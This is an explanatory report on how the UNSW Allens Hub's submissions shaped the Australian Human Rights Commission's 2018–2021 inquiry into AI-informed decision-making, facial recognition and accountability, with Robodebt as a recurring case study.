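# The Allens Hub and the Australian Human Rights Commission's Human Rights and Technology project, 2018–2021

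## The inquiry and the hub's part in it

From 2018 to 2021, the Australian Human Rights Commission, the country's independent statutory human rights body, ran a national inquiry called the Human Rights and Technology project. The inquiry dealt mainly with the use of artificial intelligence (AI) to make decisions about people and with the access of people with disability to digital communication technology. The Allens Hub for Technology, Law and Innovation, a research centre at UNSW Sydney, responded to every round of public consultation. The hub shared the Commission's aims but disputed several of the legal tools the Commission proposed, so their exchange is a fair test of how much outside experts can change in a law reform inquiry.

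A 1986 Act of Parliament created the Commission to promote and protect human rights, partly by inquiring into problems and reporting on them. The Commission can recommend new laws, but its recommendations do not bind the government, and only Parliament, ministers and agencies can turn them into rules. Edward Santow, the Human Rights Commissioner, led the project, and its last formal step was a letter presenting the report to the Attorney-General and the Assistant Minister.

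Santow set out the reasons for the project in the foreword to the Australian Human Rights Commission's Issues Paper (2018). New technology promised large benefits but could also deepen inequality, and the same device could often help or harm. A 3-D printer can make a cheap prosthetic limb or a gun, and a drone can carry blood to an accident or fire a weapon. Santow also thought that public debate was too piecemeal, with people arguing about issues such as facial recognition without asking what the separate controversies meant as a whole. Santow took this complaint from the anthropologist Genevieve Bell's 2017 Boyer lectures. The Commission considered existing human rights standards adaptable enough, and saw its task as applying them to new circumstances rather than writing new ones.

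In a May 2019 interview for Devex's *Q&A*, Santow explained why the Australian Human Rights Commission was running the inquiry rather than a privacy or consumer regulator. He said the Commission had something unique to offer as Australia's authoritative voice on rights. His tone was sharper by the end of that year. In the Commission's press release *Commission calls for ethical AI* (2019), he spoke of technology being "beta tested" on vulnerable members of the community and of AI being used for high-stakes decisions with serious effects on individuals.

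### From Issues Paper to Final Report

The Commission formally launched the project at an international conference in Sydney on 24 July 2018 and published the Issues Paper at the same time. The Issues Paper gave background and asked how Australia should regulate new technology, how it could protect human rights when AI informs a decision, and what would make technology more accessible to people with disability. The Commission asked for written answers by 2 October. It planned to publish a Discussion Paper in early 2019 and a Final Report by early 2020, but met neither date.

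The Commission wrote a White Paper on the governance of AI with the World Economic Forum, a Swiss-based organisation that brings together business and political leaders. The paper came out in early 2019 and grew out of a question in the Issues Paper. The Commission and the Forum started from the hypothesis that Australia had to match innovation in AI with innovation in governing it. Their main question was whether the country needed an organisation to take a central role in promoting responsible innovation. They called such a body a Responsible Innovation Organisation.

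The Discussion Paper followed on 16 December 2019 and ran to 232 pages, as Global Government Forum's *Australia sets out proposals to protect public from dangers of emerging tech* (2019) reported. In it, the Commission moved from open questions to draft reforms, set out as numbered proposals with lettered questions alongside. The Commission had found that the public responded most strongly on AI, and the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Discussion Paper* (2019) page gives three goals: AI should comply with human rights law, its users should minimise harm, and someone should be accountable for how it is used. The draft reforms included a moratorium on potentially harmful uses of facial recognition, and a right for people to understand and challenge significant decisions made with AI. Critics could have the most influence at this stage, because the Commission had committed itself to specific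 wording but had not yet recommended anything to the government.

*Human Rights and Technology Final Report* (Farthing, Howell and colleagues, 2021) is dated 1 March 2021, but the Commission did not release it until May. It has four parts. Part A covers a national strategy for new technologies. Part B, by far the most important for the hub's arguments, covers AI: decisions by government and by companies, discrimination, and facial recognition. Part C proposes an AI Safety Commissioner, and Part D covers accessible technology. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Australians Deserve Technology that Protects Human Rights* (2021), the release that announced the report, reports 38 recommendations and three years of consultation through interviews with experts, roundtables, written submissions and a national survey.

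The hub took part mainly by sending in submissions, as hundreds of others did. It was not one of the Commission's four major partners, which supplied expertise and some of the resources: the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills, the legal publisher LexisNexis and the University of Technology Sydney. Its director did not sit on the Commission's Expert Reference Group, which met quarterly, advised on strategy and recommendations, and reviewed the Final Report before publication. Bell and Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at UNSW, were members of the group.

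### A research centre with a law firm's name

The hub was a partnership between UNSW's law school and Allens, a commercial law firm that works across Australia and Asia. According to the hub's website, it operated from 1 November 2017 until 1 June 2024, so it was less than a year old when the inquiry began. Allens announced at the launch that 22 UNSW academics would work with the firm's staff on disruptions to law and legal practice, including the growing reliance on data-driven decisions. Lyria Bennett Moses, then an associate professor who studied how law responds to technological change, became director.

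The firm's managing partner, Richard Spurio, said openly that he expected the partnership to turn academic research quickly into advice for clients. Anna Collyer, the partner in charge of innovation, joined the hub's steering committee and said that the law had to balance "helping and hindering". Another partner, Ian McGill, joined the advisory board. Readers might reasonably wonder whether the submissions argued the case of the firm's corporate clients.

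The hub addressed part of that worry itself. The Allens Hub's *AHRC Discussion Paper on Human Rights and Technology* (2020), its last submission to the inquiry, says that the signatories were giving their views as researchers, not the institutional position of UNSW, Allens or the two other institutions to which some of them belonged. The positions they took are better evidence of independence than this disclaimer, and do not follow a corporate line. The signatories opposed a legal presumption that would have burdened companies as well as agencies, but they also wanted a moratorium on police use of facial recognition, and freedom of information laws that would make it harder for agencies to withhold software code as commercially valuable. One of the Commission's own partners was also a large commercial law firm, Herbert Smith Freehills, which lent it a member of staff and made a submission.

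### Three submissions and a roundtable

The hub's first contribution was its 2018 *Response to Issues Paper on Human Rights and Technology*, which the Commission numbered 70. UNSW's *Select Publications* names ten authors: A. Yu, A. Lo, R. Clarke, B. Farbenblum, D. Joyce, M. De Leeuw, L. Bennett Moses, K. Manwaring, J. Nolan and M. Zalnieriute. These details come from UNSW's lists, which do not describe the response's arguments.

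The hub made its second submission, number 38 in that round, on 13 March 2019 in response to the White Paper. According to the abstract, posted under the title *Response to ‘Artificial Intelligence: Governance and Leadership’ White Paper Consultation* (2019), the hub answered only the questions relevant to its research. These were chiefly whether and how to regulate systems that involve AI or automation, and what the proposed Responsible Innovation Organisation should look like. In a notice the next day, *Hub Submission* (2019), the hub stressed the need to keep the focus on human rights and the risks to individuals.

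Number 52, the response to the Discussion Paper, is dated 17 March 2020 and has four signatories: Bennett Moses, the hub member Genna Churches, and Andrew Ray and Bridie Adams, two law students at the Australian National University who were also researchers at the National Judicial College of Australia. The response focused on two of the Commission's proposals (the national strategy and the facial recognition moratorium) and four of its questions, and made eight recommendations. Its broadest objection was to using the term "artificial intelligence" to define what the rules should cover.

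Bennett Moses is the only person named on both the 2018 and 2020 submissions, so "the hub argued" refers to a small, changing group of scholars around one director. Kayleen Manwaring, one of ten people named on the 2018 submission, also sent the Commission her own submission in that round, as did Roger Clarke, presumably the R. Clarke on UNSW's list. If an idea from this group appears in the Final Report, it could have arrived by more than one route.

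Some time after the third submission, the hub hosted a roundtable with the Commission on the Discussion Paper. In its undated notice of the event, *Hub roundtable discussion with Australian Human Rights Commission*, the hub looked forward to the next phase of the Commission's work, which places the meeting before the Final Report. Researchers from social science, medicine and computer science joined the lawyers. They discussed scope, consultation and facial recognition, which the written submission had covered, and topics it had barely touched, such as inequality and the use of AI in health care. The hub listed the topics but did not record what anyone concluded or how the Commission's staff replied. The roundtable may have been the hub's best chance to persuade the Commission, since the hub was talking with the people drafting the recommendations, but its effect is the hardest to trace of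 all the hub's contributions.

The Commission received many written submissions besides the hub's. Farthing and colleagues list every named submission in an appendix and give the number of confidential ones.

| Consultation | Named submissions | Confidential | The hub's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues Paper, July 2018 | 104 | 14 | No. 70 (2018) |
| White Paper, early 2019 | 56 | 7 | No. 38 (13 March 2019) |
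| Discussion Paper, December 2019 | 98 | 10 | No. 52 (17 March 2020), then the roundtable |

That makes 289 submissions, three of them from the hub. The others came from Google, Microsoft, Telstra, banks, trade unions, privacy regulators, disability organisations and many private individuals. Only nine named submitters made their own submissions in all three rounds, including the hub, the Law Council of Australia, the federal information commissioner's office and the digital rights group Access Now.

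The Commission read what the hub sent. In the chapter on a national strategy, Farthing and colleagues quote a long sentence from the hub's 2020 submission on why legal frameworks need adjusting as technology changes, and use it to support the need for expert legal and technical input. They also cite the hub among about thirty submissions in favour of having a strategy. These citations are weak evidence that the hub influenced the Commission, which had proposed the strategy before the hub endorsed it. The quotation also doesn't convey the hub's full point in that passage, which was that human rights should be one part of a wider law reform task. Finding out whether the hub's arguments changed the Commission's position requires comparing its proposals of December 2019 with its recommendations of 2021.

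### Five legal ideas

That comparison depends on a few terms from Australian law. Suppose a government agency tells a woman she was overpaid benefits and must repay $3,000. Under the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977, she can often require a statement of reasons, which is a written explanation, in terms she can understand, of how the agency reached its decision. She may then have two ways to challenge the decision. In judicial review, a court considers only whether the decision was lawful, including whether the agency had the power to make it and followed the rules. If the decision was unlawful, the court will usually send the matter back for the agency to decide again. In merits review, a new decision-maker, often a tribunal, re-examines evidence such as her payslips, works out the right decision, and can change the amount she owes or cancel the debt. As Hogan-Doran (2017)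 observed in *Computer says no*, courts and other watchdogs have traditionally relied on these tools to keep government decisions transparent and accountable, and automation puts the tools under strain. They apply mainly to government, and a company that turns down a customer rarely has to give reasons.

A rebuttable presumption is something the law assumes to be true until the other side proves otherwise, so it shifts the burden of proof. If the law presumed that an unexplained decision was unlawful, the agency would have to show that nothing had gone wrong inside its software, instead of the woman having to show what had. Technological neutrality is the principle that legal rights and duties should not depend on which technology is used. Under this principle, she should have the same rights whether a clerk with a calculator or a machine-learning system worked out her debt. The two ideas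 can conflict, because a presumption that applies only to decisions made with AI gives some people a legal advantage over others with the same complaint.

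## Deciding which decisions and technologies the rules should cover

Before a law can protect the woman with the $3,000 debt, its drafters have to decide when it applies. In 2019 the Commission proposed to tie its reforms to "AI-informed decision making". The Commission's *Human Rights and Technology Project Discussion Paper Submission Form* applies the term to decisions in which AI played a material part and which change a person's legal position or affect them in a similarly significant way. In Question A, the Commission asked whether this definition was appropriate for regulation. The definition's scope depended largely on what counted as AI, which the Commission had described broadly as "the range of technologies exhibiting some characteristics of human intelligence".

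### The hub's case against "artificial intelligence"

The Allens Hub called this an unhelpful way to set the scope, mainly because it was both too broad and too narrow. A calculator would qualify, since a person uses intelligence to divide two large numbers. So might some smart contracts, which are agreements carried out automatically by computer code. Yet the definition would miss Robodebt, the welfare debt scheme that the Commission repeatedly cited as a warning, because Robodebt owed more to "human mismanagement and hubris" than to anything like intelligence. It would also cover a machine that found statistical correlations and discriminated based on them, but not a person who did the same using ordinary statistics.

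The hub also disliked the word "intelligence" because it is a compliment, and people need protection from the methods agencies and companies use whether or not those methods imitate an admirable trait. The word also compares machines to people, although machines use different techniques to perform similar tasks. The hub thought it more useful to ask how a tool works and whether it suits the job. It added that techniques will keep changing, and computer scientists may not classify the next ones as AI.

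Question A's requirement of a significant effect weakens the calculator example, because it would exclude nearly every use of a calculator, though it would not bring in the cases that the definition missed. The example is also hard to reconcile with the claim about Robodebt. If division counts as intelligence when a calculator does it, it should count when a welfare agency's computer does it, no matter how foolish the officials in charge are. Still, the examples together show that nobody could tell from the definition what it covered. A person with an unlawful debt might have to prove that the agency's software was AI before they could challenge the debt.

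The hub wanted the Commission to ask instead how the law can protect human rights as decision-making changes. Those changes include more automation and more data-driven inference (drawing conclusions about people from correlations in data). AI research helped cause the changes, but the inquiry would not be limited to AI. The right legal response would depend on context, including the technique involved and whether a government or a company was making the decision.

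### Robodebt and three other tools

Robodebt used an algorithm to compare the income a person had declared to the tax office with the income they had reported to Centrelink, the welfare agency. It treated any discrepancy as evidence of undeclared income and automatically sent the person a debt notice. The calculation was simple, but its results were often wrong because it spread annual income evenly over the year's fortnights. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months and then lived on benefits for six months would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when they had correctly reported earning nothing.

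According to the Australian Human Rights Commission's Final Report, the government announced in May 2020 that it would refund $721 million to 373,000 people for 470,000 debts. That November it agreed to settle a class action by paying $112 million in compensation and giving up another $398 million in wrongly raised debts, bringing the total to about $1.2 billion. A royal commission later investigated the scheme, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million in compensation.

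A welfare agency that wants to recover overpayments could use any of four tools. An officer could work out one person's debt on a calculator. The agency could automate the whole process, as in Robodebt. An analyst could run a regression, a standard statistical method, to estimate how the chance of an overpayment varies with factors such as age and postcode, and refer the people with the highest estimated chance for investigation. Or the agency could choose whom to investigate with a random forest, a machine-learning method that builds many decision trees from samples of the data and combines their results.

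| Tool | Under the 2019 definition | Under the hub's question |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator | In, on a literal reading | Little has changed in how the agency decides, so existing law should be enough |
| Robodebt | Doubtful | In: automation let one bad assumption reach hundreds of thousands of people |
| Regression run by an analyst | Probably out | In: the agency singles people out because of patterns among others |
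| Random forest | In | In, for the same reason, and the result may be harder to explain |

The example of the regression and the random forest best supports the hub's position. Both could put the same woman on the same list because of her postcode, and it is hard to see why her protection should depend on which method the agency used.

However, while the hub's question can guide an inquiry, a court can't apply it as a test, so someone still has to write a rule. The hub would have done this within each area of law, for instance by changing discrimination law to cover data-driven inference by any method. Drafters would then have to define data-driven inference. That is probably the easier job, because the phrase describes what an agency does with data, not how sophisticated its software is.

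### What the Commission changed

In the Final Report, the Australian Human Rights Commission acknowledged "valid criticism" that the term AI can be ambiguous and misleading, and cited the hub's submission as an example. It kept the term because it is widely used, but said it would name specific techniques where practical. Its new description presented AI as a cluster of technologies that includes machine learning, neural networks, algorithmic decision making and some forms of automation. This description did not depend on a resemblance to human intelligence.

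The Commission also defined AI-informed decision making more fully, as a decision or decision-making process that AI materially assists and that has a legal or similarly significant effect for an individual. It included the process because a tool for predicting reoffending that gives weight to race can raise a human rights problem regardless of the outcome in any particular case. The word "materially" excludes trivial uses, such as typing up a decision in a word processor that has AI features. The wording about effects comes from the European Union's data protection law. A decision about a social security benefit has a legal effect, while the automatic refusal of an online credit application has a similarly significant one.

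This wider description meets the hub's objection about Robodebt. The Commission explained automation as a system that automatically applies algorithms or other rules to particular facts, whether it makes the final decision or only advises a human. Robodebt clearly fits, and the Commission used it as the report's first case study, titled "AI used in social services". According to the hub, however, most computer scientists would not call Robodebt AI. It is also still unclear whether the analyst's regression is covered. The Commission's list of techniques associated with AI includes mathematical formulae, which would bring in the regression but perhaps the calculator too. New Zealand's Algorithm Charter, which the Commission described in the same chapter, avoids this difficulty by referring to algorithms and expressly including regression models.

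The vagueness would do less harm because the Commission no longer proposed a statutory definition, reasoning that legal rights and duties should not depend on whether a decision involved AI. It gave three reasons for generally opposing laws aimed at AI itself. AI has almost limitless uses, so no general principles would suit them all. The term has no fixed legal meaning, so drafters could not make such a law precise. People are mostly affected by how a technology is used, so dictating the method can hold back innovation for little benefit. The Commission preferred to regulate outcomes. For example, a law might require a fair procedure and leave the decision-maker to work out how to provide one.

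This is very close to what the hub had argued, but the Commission cited Herbert Smith Freehills, the company Element AI and a submitter named R. Chalmers for the central point, that law should generally regulate decisions and not the technology behind them. It quoted the hub a little later, on the importance of context, and cited Herbert Smith Freehills there as well. The hub can fairly claim some credit for the Commission's admission about the word "AI". On the larger change, it was one of several submitters who argued for the same approach, including the Commission's own partner.

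The Commission also did not fully follow its principle. It recommended legislation that would require a human rights impact assessment before a government agency used an AI-informed decision-making system, and it wanted agencies to notify people when AI was materially used in an administrative decision. Both duties depend on whether an agency uses AI, so they need a legal test of what counts as AI. An agency that wanted to avoid them would have reason to describe its system as ordinary automation, which is the problem the hub had raised.

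### The hub's later submissions

The hub later became more relaxed about definitions. Its *Supporting Responsible AI* (2023), a submission to the federal industry department, accepts that no single definition of AI is best, since one might suit a university course and another a regulation. The hub wrote the submission with UNSW's Regulatory Laboratory, whose outside funding came mainly from Google, but it made the same argument about scope as it had to the Commission three years earlier and again used Robodebt as an example.

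In 2023, the hub added the principle that a law should name a technology only when the problem is specific to that technology. Human cloning is one such case. Australia could not sensibly prohibit the existence of human clones, because identical twins are clones, so it prohibited particular techniques for making them and had to define those techniques. Most of the harms that people associate with AI are not specific to it. Fake photographs existed before AI, and people can write disinformation without it.

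In a submission to a Senate committee, the UNSW Allens Hub (2024) applied the same reasoning to bias and error. Bias can come from AI, from statistics calculated more manually or from human judgement, so the hub wanted Parliament to rewrite discrimination law to cover all of them. It criticised the European Union's AI Act for basing regulation on a definition of AI fixed at one point in time. It also warned that AI makes errors more likely in some settings and less likely in others, so a law that addresses only AI's errors could increase errors overall. This is a better argument than any the 2020 submission made about calculators, because it identifies a harm that a poorly defined scope could cause. If a rule makes the more accurate method harder to use, some agencies will go back to the less accurate one.

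In 2023 the UNSW Allens Hub departed from its own advice by proposing a ban on AI as the primary decision-maker in some settings where it could cause significant harm, such as the use of lethal force and the work of judges and juries. Such a ban needs a definition of AI. Most computer scientists might not call a simple program that decided guilt by a fixed points system AI, but it would be at least as objectionable as a neural network doing the same job.

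### Facial recognition as the exception

The Commission made one large exception to its preference for regulating outcomes. In Proposal 11 of the Discussion Paper, it called for a legal moratorium on the use of facial recognition in decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect until an appropriate legal framework was in place. The proposal covered other users as well as the police.

The Allens Hub supported a moratorium, mainly citing the case of Clearview AI, a company that had scraped three billion photographs from social media for a facial recognition system. In early 2020, Australian police were reported to be using it. The hub feared that police would adopt the technology before Parliament had legislated for it, as had happened before 2007, when law enforcement and other agencies obtained people's location data without legislation governing access. A parliamentary committee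 had recently rejected the government's own identity-matching bills and asked for new drafts with stronger privacy safeguards, parliamentary oversight and annual reporting. Any police force already using Clearview was doing so without a comparable framework. The hub added that hackers had recently accessed Clearview's client database, and that the system could lead to a wrongful arrest because its accuracy was unknown.

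Nearly all of this concerns the police, and the hub did not make clear how broad a moratorium it supported. In the body of its submission, the hub agreed with a moratorium under a heading that sets out the Commission's broad proposal. In the list of recommendations at the front, it recommended a moratorium only on use by law enforcement agencies, which would let shops and schools keep using the technology.

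The Australian Human Rights Commission named the hub among nine submitters that backed a limited moratorium. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the Commonwealth Bank and Herbert Smith Freehills opposed even a limited one, arguing that it could create uncertainty and slow the technology's adoption. The Commission's final recommendations were nevertheless broader than Proposal 11. It asked federal, state and territory governments to legislate on facial recognition and other biometric technology, which identifies people by physical features. Until they did, it wanted a moratorium on using such technology in significant decisions or wherever the risk to human rights was high, as in policing.

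The Commission's reasons depended largely on the difference between two uses of facial recognition. One-to-one recognition checks whether a face matches a single stored image, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. One-to-many recognition searches a database to identify someone, which is harder to do accurately and much more useful for surveillance. The Commission worried that errors disproportionately affected women and people with darker skin, that trials were taking place in live settings where mistakes were hard to undo, and that the spread of cameras could lead to mass surveillance. It cited an independent review of trials by London's Metropolitan Police in which the software produced 42 matches. Operators rejected 16 as not credible, and officers lost four people in the crowd. Officers stopped the other 22 people, 14 of whom were the wrong person.

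A moratorium on one technology fits the hub's insistence on context if it is the narrow one in the hub's list of recommendations, which names both a technology and a setting. The hub had also said in 2020 that some technologies, perhaps including fully autonomous weapons, might deserve an outright ban. Its 2023 principle gives a firmer basis, since the hub named biometrics for mass identification there as a case where the problem and the technology coincide. They coincide closely for surveillance, because no number of officers with photographs could identify everyone in a crowd. They do so less for some of the other arguments, because error rates can fall as the software improves and, in the hub's own example about location data, police got ahead of the law with a different technology.

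In June 2026, with no moratorium in place, Western Australia Police began a trial of live facial recognition from a marked van. McConvey (2026) reported in *Western Australia privacy commissioner not consulted on police facial recognition trial* that the force had not consulted the state's privacy commissioner. By August, the privacy watchdog and Aboriginal advocates were calling the consultation rushed and inadequate, according to Burt (2026) in *Western Australia Police criticized for cutting corners on LFR consultation, PIA*. In 2021 the Commission had reported concerns that Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people were more likely to suffer from the technology's errors, and had asked for in-depth consultation before governments legislated.

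For companies, the main limits come from the federal Privacy Act, which covers federal agencies and some private organisations but not state police. The leading case concerns Bunnings, a hardware chain that used facial recognition in 62 stores at various times between 2018 and 2021. The Privacy Commissioner ruled against the company in November 2024. Klimt, Brown and Suzuki (2026) explain in *Bunnings "wins" appeal on Facial Recognition Technology* that the Administrative Review Tribunal set aside part of that ruling on 4 February 2026. It held that Bunnings could scan faces without consent for the limited purpose of fighting serious retail crime and protecting people in its stores. But the tribunal agreed that Bunnings had failed to notify customers properly. According to the OAIC, the federal privacy regulator, the tribunal also said the company should have carried out a formal risk assessment.

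The tribunal decided the case on context, much as the hub recommends for most technologies. It considered the size and layout of the stores, the record of violence by repeat offenders, and Bunnings' sale of axes and drills that a person could use as weapons. The Privacy Commissioner did not appeal, and in OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision* told retailers to treat the decision as a case study "rather than a green light". Margarita Vladimirova of Monash University warned in *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all* that the decision could lead to widespread use of facial recognition in shops. Bunnings has since planned to scan shoppers across the country, according to Information Age's *Bunnings to scan shoppers’ faces across Australia* (2026).

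Companies must therefore assess each use for themselves, and a regulator or tribunal may disagree years later. In the Bunnings case, the final ruling came more than four years after the disputed scanning ended, and the tribunal is not due to hear a similar case about the retailer Kmart until early 2027. With a moratorium, the rules would have been in place before the cameras were used. OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces* calls for a "precautionary approach" and reports that 45% of Australians surveyed in 2026 counted facial recognition among their biggest privacy risks, up from 27% in 2023.

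## Making decision-makers answerable: reasons, information and human review

A rule that covers the right decisions does little for someone who can't find out why a decision went against her. AI can make the reasons harder to find out, because even the operators of some systems, known as "black box" AI, can't explain the results. In 2019 the Commission proposed that anyone already entitled to an explanation should be able to demand both a lay explanation and a technical one that an expert could check. It also proposed that nobody should use a system that could not produce reasonable explanations for decisions that could infringe human rights. The Commission asked in Questions B, C and D how much further the law should go.

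### When nobody can explain the decision

The Australian Human Rights Commission asked in Question B whether the law should create a rebuttable presumption that an AI-informed decision was unlawful if the person responsible for it did not give a reasonable explanation.

The Allens Hub opposed the presumption. Companies rarely have to give reasons for their decisions, and the hub did not see why using AI should change that. The law does not make people explain whom they marry, for example, even if they take a computer's advice. The hub also thought it was unclear which constitutional power would support a law making private decisions unlawful. Where agencies already had to give reasons, it could not see what the presumption would add, since courts would look unfavourably on some decisions made without them. It also objected that a presumption limited to AI would breach technological neutrality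 by creating special rights, which people might try to claim even when AI had played only a tangential part in their case.

The hub preferred to make explanations easier to produce. It welcomed the Commission's call for research on the problem, but wanted the government to encourage that research by changing the priorities of existing programs at the Australian Research Council, which funds university research. It also suggested that Australian or international standards could cover how to generate explanations.

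Nine submissions supported the presumption as a human rights safeguard. One was a joint submission from five civil liberties and privacy groups, and others came from the law firm Maurice Blackburn, the Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Legal Service in Queensland and the information and privacy regulator in New South Wales. The Commission recorded little more of their reasoning, but the case for the presumption is strong when the decision-maker is a government agency.

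Suppose an agency uses a model to refuse a woman's claim for unemployment benefits, and nobody there can explain her score. She has a right to reasons, but ordering the agency to provide them achieves nothing if it has none to give. To overturn the refusal in court, she would have to prove a legal error in software she has never seen. The agency chose the software and holds the data, so it is better placed to show that the decision was lawful. The presumption would require the agency to show this, and would discourage it from buying an unexplainable system. If the refusal was sound, the agency might still be able to defend it by having an officer check her claim against the rules.

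This is a good answer to the hub's point that the presumption would add little where agencies already owe reasons. A court's likely disapproval protects the woman less than a rule would. The hub also accepted that experts probably couldn't tell whether a deep-learning system, which finds its own patterns in training data, was applying the criteria Parliament had approved. She would then have little hope of proving that it wasn't.

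The constitutional objection, that the federal Parliament can legislate only on certain subjects, is also weaker than it sounds. Those subjects include trading corporations and banking, and federal law already forbids companies to discriminate. The Commission recorded the objection as a doubt about the "legal policy basis" for such a law, citing the hub and the accounting firm KPMG.

Technological neutrality is a better objection, but it applies only to a presumption limited to AI. The Actuaries Institute commented on the related proposal to keep unexplainable systems out of use, and thought it reasonable to apply the idea in any context. A presumption about all unexplained government decisions would cover those made by clerks as well as those made by models. Extending it to all private decisions would be drastic, because a landlord who turned down a tenant without giving a reason would have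 to prove that the refusal was lawful. The hub was therefore more persuasive about companies than about government agencies.

In the Final Report, the Australian Human Rights Commission did not recommend the presumption. It dealt with unexplained decisions through several narrower recommendations instead:

| Recommendation | Aimed at | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Federal government | Stop it making administrative decisions, with or without AI, if the decision-maker cannot generate reasons or a technical explanation for the person affected |
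| 6 | Federal government | Apply any existing right to reasons however the decision is made, and add a right to a technical explanation within a reasonable time of a valid request |
| 11 | Companies and other legal persons | Presume, unless rebutted, that whoever is responsible for making a decision is legally liable for it, however it is made |
| 12 | Centres of expertise | Give priority to research on explainable AI |
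| 13 | Companies and other legal persons | Require compliance with orders to produce information even if technology makes this difficult, and allow an adverse inference if technology is the reason for failure |

Recommendation 11 concerns who must answer for a harmful decision, such as a bank or its software supplier. It came from a separate 2019 proposal and, despite its wording, does not revive the presumption of unlawfulness. Recommendation 13 is the closest substitute for that presumption. It would apply only if a company failed to produce material that a court, regulator or similar body had ordered it to produce. The body could then draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that the missing evidence would probably have hurt the company, but it would not have to. The recommendation also applies to any technology, so it avoids most of the hub's objections.

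For agencies, Recommendation 5 is stricter than the presumption, because it would bar them from using an unexplainable system. But it states no consequence for an agency that does so anyway, and Recommendation 13 is in the chapter on the private sector. The woman refused benefits would therefore get no new help proving her case. The word "or" is another weakness, because an agency could comply by giving a technical explanation she could not understand.

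Recommendation 6 would also make clear that, where people have a right to reasons, the word "decision" includes automated decisions. It would not settle whether a court can review such a decision. *Pintarich*, a 2018 case, concerned a computer-generated letter from the tax office. Most of the judges held that the letter was not a reviewable decision, because a decision requires a mental process as well as some outward sign of its conclusion. On that reasoning, a fully automated refusal might not be a decision at all. The Commission discussed the case separately, under judicial review, and said only that reform might be necessary in future. The case is a problem for the hub's reliance on existing law, because that law may give people no way to challenge a refusal that no human considered.

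The Commission never directly explained why it dropped the presumption. It accepted, as the hub had argued, that using AI should not automatically create a duty to give reasons where none existed, and it acknowledged "genuine commercial and technical obstacles". Eight submitters, including the hub, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, had opposed the presumption or given it only qualified support. The Commission credited only the hub and the Commonwealth Bank with the neutrality argument. On research, the Commission noted the hub's suggestion but still addressed Recommendation 12 to centres of expertise, as it had in 2019.

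In 2020 the hub's director, Bennett Moses, and Santow, the Commissioner leading the inquiry, published an article together on the right to reasons. The Commission cited it for the argument that a wholly opaque government decision might be unconstitutional if its opacity prevented a court from reviewing it. The hub may therefore have influenced the Commission on this subject through that collaboration as well as through its submission.

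### Access to technical information

Question C asked whether the law should give better access to technical information, such as algorithms, to make it easier to assess whether an AI system was lawful. The Allens Hub thought this was the wrong focus. Training data could include personal information, which privacy law generally protects from release, and companies might keep their methods secret for commercial reasons. The information might not help people assess a decision either, and both sides would need to pay experts to interpret it. Agencies already had to provide statements of reasons, and if these were not enough, the hub wanted the Australian Law Reform Commission to consider the matter first.

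For government decisions, the hub's main alternative was stronger freedom of information law. Agencies had refused to release the code behind some automated decisions, arguing that it was commercially valuable, and the hub wanted Parliament to narrow such exemptions. It also suggested giving Senate and other inquiries stronger powers to obtain information from agencies, and using procurement rules to favour open-source software where secrecy would conflict with an agency's duty to be transparent. The hub added that agencies might already have to publish algorithms and their underlying data under a rule protecting people from harm from unpublished policies.

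These arguments partly conflict. If technical information would rarely help an applicant, she gains little from getting it under freedom of information law, and publishing the underlying data could raise the same privacy problem. The better argument for the hub's approach is that journalists, researchers and members of Parliament could use the information to find faults affecting everyone. A published description of Robodebt's income averaging could have exposed its central mistake without anyone examining individual debts.

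The Commission disagreed with the hub about government decisions. Under Recommendation 6, a person with a right to reasons could also ask for a technical explanation that an expert could assess and validate. The Commission thought that ordinary reasons would usually be enough, but that someone might need to check whether they were the real reasons for the decision. An agency can write a plausible account of a refusal without knowing what drove the model's result, so the hub's position has a serious gap. The technical explanation might cover the data, how developers trained and tested the system, and the factors behind the result, but the Commission left the details to later guidance.

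The Commission gave the example of a consumer law case about the travel website Trivago, in which a judge relied on four computer scientists to explain how its algorithm recommended offers. The case shows that technical evidence can settle a legal question, but it also supports the hub's warning about cost, because few people refused a benefit could pay for even one such expert. The Commission noted a suggestion that the government could provide neutral experts, from an article by Bennett Moses, Monika Zalnieriute and George Williams. Zalnieriute had also worked on the hub's 2018 submission. Other submitters proposed having an independent professional review the system, which would limit the disclosure of personal and commercial information.

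The hub had less success with its alternatives. The Commission cited three other submissions on changing information access laws, but not the hub's, and recommended no such change in its chapters on accountability. In Recommendation 16, it proposed changing procurement law, policy and guidance to protect human rights in the design and development of AI tools that the government buys. The recommendation built on a proposal the Commission had made in 2019 and did not require open-source software.

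### When a person should decide

Question D asked how the law should require or encourage human intervention. The Allens Hub wanted a human to make the new decision whenever someone successfully challenged an automated government decision, because an automated system given the same facts would probably produce the same answer. The hub also expected this requirement to encourage agencies to design systems that their staff could review.

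If the law required human involvement at the first stage, the hub wanted the amount of involvement to depend on the possible harm. A weapon that selects and fires at targets needs significant human control, because nobody can reverse a death. A parking fine or speeding ticket may not need a human at first, if the later review is rigorous. Canada's directive on automated decisions, which the Commission described, uses a similar scale and requires a human to make the final decision when the likely impact is high.

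The hub's scale is based on the impact of each individual decision, so it can understate the harm from a faulty system that makes many small errors, such as issuing thousands of wrong parking fines. A right of review helps only people who know about it and have time to use it. The Commission recommended an independent audit of the government's current and planned uses of AI, and human monitoring of whole systems, which could catch errors that nobody had challenged.

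In Recommendation 8, the Australian Human Rights Commission called for legislation to create or ensure a right to merits review for any AI-informed administrative decision, generally before an independent tribunal. A tribunal member could then make a new decision, as the hub wanted. But the Commission did not recommend requiring a human to make the new decision when a court sends a case back to an agency. It said that agencies should provide internal review by a human, and that the human rights impact assessment carried out before a system came into use should cover this.

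Recommendation 8 also conflicts with technological neutrality. The Commission acknowledged that the recommendation would change the law only for AI-informed decisions that did not already have merits review. If two people were refused the same thing, one by a clerk alone and the other in an AI-informed decision, only the second would gain a right to go to a tribunal. The hub had opposed this sort of special right in its answer to Question B.

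The Commission nevertheless listed the hub as a supporter of a clear right to merits review. The hub had relied on strong review rights, but its specific request was about who should remake a decision. The Commission cited the hub's submission in 16 notes on the three questions, usually alongside others. It relied on the hub alone for only two points: that giving reasons could reveal personal information, and that review should provide lessons for improving the system.

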